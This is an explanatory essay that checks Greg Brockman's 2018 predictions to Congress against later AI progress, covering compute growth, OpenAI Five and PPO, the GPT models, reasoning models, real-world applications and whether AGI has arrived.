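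Efficiency gains multiply with growth in compute, so fivefold growth in compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency combine to about 30-fold a year. The same calculation gives about 20-fold a year for 2012 to 2018, when compute grew 11.5-fold a year, doubling every 3.4 months, and efficiency improved 1.7-fold. The comparison is rough because one efficiency figure comes from images and the other from a range of tests of language models. Still, it suggests that better methods have made up for the slower growth in compute, though only after a pause of more than two years.

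Growth in compute and progress in methods aren't fully independent. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or not at all in small training runs but much more in large ones. Some apparent progress in methods would therefore have been of little use if compute had stayed at its 2018 level.

The clearest evidence of efficiency gains comes from Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training on text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI's old trend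 would have reached that amount by mid-2020.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the limit covers later stages of training as well as the first. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thought that some of them used less than 10^26. If other outside estimates are also too high, compute has grown more slowly than the table above suggests, and Brockman's forecast missed by even more.

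Part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The tests used different settings, which could explain small gaps in score but probably not o3's 12-point lead.

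### Data and chips

Brockman also told Congress that data and compute were "rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks". He was largely right about labelled data. Human labelling is no longer the main constraint, since language models learn from ordinary text, as he expected, and reasoning models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. But the demand for text has grown, from the 7,000 books behind the first GPT to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and far more since. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, between 2026 and 2032, developers would begin training on roughly all the public text people have written, so the supply of good text may become the main constraint.

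Brockman was wrong about compute, which is scarcer than ever relative to demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Brockman now agrees, saying in April 2026 that "there will never be enough compute to satisfy demand", according to a profile on the CEO Interviews site.

New chips helped training compute grow, as Brockman expected, but most of them did not come from the 45 or more hardware startups that OpenAI was tracking. Nvidia, which already dominated the market in 2018, made the chips used to train GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation now accounts for a majority of new spending on AI chips. Graphcore, a British company that was among the best-funded startups of the time, sold itself to SoftBank in 2024. Nvidia's strongest competition has come from the chips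 that Broadcom makes with Google. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of these chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Chip production could soon limit the growth of training compute too. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute. The leading laboratories have outgrown the supply because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more.

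## What AI systems learned to do after Dota 2

Growth in compute mattered to Brockman's argument only because of what it let AI systems do. His best example in 2018 was OpenAI Five, a team of five bots that played the video game Dota 2. The bots later beat the world champions but never learned to do anything else. The more general systems came from a much smaller OpenAI project, a language model that the company released the month he testified.

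### How the bots learned

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases at opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, a "hero", and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the finished system as a network with about 159 million weights, which ran in five copies, one per hero. Several times a second, each copy took in about 16,000 values describing the game and picked one of thousands of possible actions.

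The network began by acting at random and improved through self-play. It played its current self in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it no longer used. The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman of OpenAI had created. PPO compares how well the game went after an action with the network's own estimate beforehand. The difference is the action's advantage, A. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

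min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2, a common choice of limits. Suppose an action had a 10% chance and turned out well. Raising its chance to 12% improves the score, but going above 12% gains nothing more, so one lucky game can't overturn what the network has already learned.

The bots could plan surprisingly far ahead. In training, a reward that arrives n steps later counts for γⁿ of its full value, where γ is slightly below 1. OpenAI (2018) raised γ to 0.9997, so a reward took about 2,300 steps, or five minutes of play, to lose half its value. In the paper that introduced PPO, the longest this took was half a second. OpenAI's researchers had expected planning over minutes to require fundamentally new methods, but running the old method at a much larger scale was enough. This is good evidence for Brockman's claim that simple methods improve with scale.

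Team members still supplied a lot of the bots' knowledge by choosing rewards for collecting gold, destroying buildings and so on, and by writing rules for which items to buy. The bots read the state of the game directly instead of looking at the screen. They could play only 17 of the 117 heroes. In short experiments, training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by about 20%, but OpenAI never trained a full-strength version that way. The bots also needed far more practice than people do. Brockman told Congress that they played as many games each day as 100 professionals had played in their lifetimes.

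### From defeat to world champions

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in Vancouver in August 2018. In an interview with The Outline that week (*Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*), Brockman said OpenAI had estimated a 30–40% chance of winning. The games had fewer restrictions than earlier matches, and a third party had picked the heroes. After one bot used a special ability at a bad time, some viewers concluded that bots would never think strategically. Brockman replied that a semi-professional player had once dismissed an earlier bot because of its odd habits, but lost to it a week later, when it still had those habits, and never beat it again.

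Brockman was right not to read much into the defeat. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that counted as wins because the human players abandoned them. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

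Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of what AlphaGo Zero had used. Berner and colleagues then trained a second version from scratch with the final settings. It used only 150 petaflop/s-days and won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Most of the original compute had therefore gone into training while the team was still changing the system and working out how to build it.

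### What the bots showed about generality

The method worked on more than one problem, but the trained bots could only play Dota 2. In *OpenAI Five intro*, a speech before an exhibition match in August 2018, Brockman said OpenAI had used the same technology to control a robotic hand. OpenAI had also written that it would ultimately judge the Dota system by its use in real-world tasks. By that standard, the results were modest. The hand solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019, but it succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, and OpenAI later closed its robotics team.

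Berner and colleagues thought their methods could solve any two-team contest in a continuous environment, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies of it could run on a computer at once. Very little paid work is like that. Accountants and nurses, for example, can't practise against copies of themselves for thousands of simulated years, and their work has no clear winner.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brockman compared the bots to insects, whose ancestors' long experience has prepared them for one environment. He didn't claim that the bots were generally intelligent. They played well against humans after training only against other bots, which surprised OpenAI, but they couldn't "go and learn calculus". Their results showed how much scale could achieve on one task, but not how close a single system was to doing most jobs. PPO proved more widely useful. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train language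 models to follow instructions, a step toward ChatGPT.

### The language models

OpenAI released its first GPT model two weeks before Brockman testified. Training it took about one petaflop/s-day of compute, roughly 1/800 as much as OpenAI Five. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* describes how Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained the model to predict the next word in books, then gave it a little extra training for each test. It beat the best earlier results on nine of 12 tests. On questions from school reading exams, for example, accuracy rose from 53% to 59%. Researchers had often designed the earlier systems for a single test, whereas GPT needed almost no redesign between tests.

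GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, worked without the extra training. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, yet it could translate, summarise and answer questions about a passage at a rudimentary level. It also set records on seven of eight tests of text prediction. In 2020, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a standard trivia test after seeing a few examples. It could add two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about 9% of five-digit sums right.

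In 2023 GPT-4 got the top mark of 5 on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. It got a 4 in calculus, where its predecessor had got the lowest mark, 1. These results show how quickly one line of models learned unrelated subjects. Four years after Brockman said his bots couldn't learn calculus, a model that OpenAI hadn't built for mathematics could pass a calculus exam.

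Brockman's 2018 evidence therefore pointed in the right general direction, but he gave the most attention to the wrong project. He presented OpenAI Five as the milestone, though he mentioned the first GPT to Congress as an example of a system that learned from unlabelled text.

### The missing idea about reasoning

In 2019 Brockman thought it "unlikely" that scaling up GPT-2 alone would produce full reasoning. He suggested having the model generate "a whole sequence of thoughts" and keeping only the end.

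That is close to what happened. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79%. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason step by step, and released it in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming and answered a set of science questions more accurately than people with PhDs. Users saw the answer and a summary of the reasoning, but not all of it.

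The fix took about five and a half years, not the decades Brockman had feared. The idea was simple, but it needed much larger language models than GPT-2 and a lot of reinforcement learning. His view that progress would need both ideas and scale holds up better here than the view that either alone would be enough.

Early reasoning models were still uneven. ARC Prize, which runs a contest of unfamiliar visual puzzles, found that o1 scored only modestly on them despite its results in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 76% on the puzzles three months later.

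Reinforcement learning still works best when there is a clear way to score the result, as there was in Dota 2. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said OpenAI had started with mathematics and programming because a computer could check the answers perfectly. A poem is much harder to grade. He said AI models could help by grading open-ended work, which would let other models train on a wider range of tasks.

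### Brockman's "next step"

In his testimony, Brockman listed four kinds of difficult real-world task that he expected AI to take on before AGI, but he gave no date. As of late 2026, AI has done best on the digital tasks.

As Brockman predicted, AI already helps with design, most clearly in software. He told Kantrowitz that with the models of December 2025, AI went from handling about 20% of a programmer's tasks to about 80%. These figures were his impression, not a measurement. He also tested AI by having it rebuild a website that had taken him months when he was learning to program. Earlier in 2025 the rebuild took about four hours and many prompts, but by December it took a single prompt.

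AI has also helped design hardware. In September 2026, Brockman described OpenAI's work on its Jalapeño chip in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers let a model keep optimising the design instead of stopping to study its changes. They could do this because they could verify that the design was still correct. They later found that many of the improvements had been on their own list, but they would never have had time to make them.

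The evidence for drugs is promising but thinner. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease. In a trial of 71 patients that the company published in 2025, lung capacity improved in those on the highest dose and declined in those on a placebo. Larger trials are needed to show whether the drug works. Brockman said only that AI would be "helping us design" such things, so his prediction came true for software and hardware, and at least partly for drugs.

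AI can also devise and perform experiments with some human help. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and their system planned and carried out two well-known types of chemical reaction. In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins. A robotic laboratory tested them, and the results guided the next round. This cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, though people still had to prepare and load materials. Brockman's example was experiments "in chemistry or neuroscience", so the chemistry alone is enough for it to have come true, at least where the laboratory is already automated.

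Surgery is the clearest case where AI hasn't fulfilled Brockman's prediction, which was that it would operate with more precision, safety and efficiency than human surgeons can. In 2022 a robot at Johns Hopkins University stitched together the intestines of live pigs more consistently than surgeons did. In 2025 another robot from the university carried out a key stage of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs, without a failure but more slowly than a surgeon. These results are impressive, but they cover only particular procedures, and tests on pigs can't establish that AI would outperform surgeons on human patients.

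Self-driving vehicles are further along. By the end of 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 driverless taxis in several American cities, providing more than 450,000 paid rides a week. The company's software decides which car should pick up each passenger. Much of what Brockman described has come true, but he imagined thousands of cars and drones working together across one city or rural area, including to deliver emergency supplies in extreme weather. Robotics in general is also behind, and Brockman told Kantrowitz that it was "still a little bit in the research phase".

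### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. AI now comes close to meeting that definition for much of the work that people do on computers.

The evidence is strongest in mathematics. In 2019 Brockman named theorem proving as the result that would impress him. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was found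 with AI and appeared in November.

AI can also work on its own for much longer than before. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

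Real jobs are often poorly specified, and results depend heavily on how much of the job a test includes. In 2025 OpenAI's *GDPval* compared AI models with experienced professionals on self-contained tasks from 44 occupations. Graders judged the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 48% of cases, and a newer OpenAI model reached 71% by that December. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and game design. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Both tests are about a year old and today's models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date. But the gap between them suggests that success on short, well-specified tasks does not prove AI can do the whole job.

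Physical work is a bigger problem for the claim that AGI is already here. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. Even if AI outperformed people at all of them, that would be slightly less than half of all work, measured by wages. Many hands-on jobs include paperwork that AI could also do, which might push the total above half. But AI doesn't yet outperform people at every remote job, so it most likely hasn't met OpenAI's definition of AGI.

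Brockman's own estimates are more optimistic, partly because he now uses an easier definition. In April 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AI was "basically like 70-80% there" by his personal definition of AGI, and that AGI would arrive within the next couple of years. He was talking about "almost any intellectual task" that people do on a computer. He said AI was already superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones. He also compared the automated researcher that OpenAI was building to a junior colleague who would go off track if left alone for too long, which falls short of "highly autonomous".

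By September he was saying "we're into the AGI era now". He told Stratechery that most people's threshold for AGI would fall around OpenAI's previous model, its new model Astra or the one after that. Astra excited him mainly because it could operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so programmers no longer had to build a special connection for each program. OpenAI had wanted to build such a system since 2015. If it works reliably, it removes a major obstacle to automating office work, but it does little for surgery or disaster clean-up. Brockman was promoting a new product at the time, and he acknowledged that AGI had turned out to be a "blurry thing" instead of a moment everyone would recognise. The more demanding definition he gave Congress in 2018 is a fairer standard for judging what he said then.
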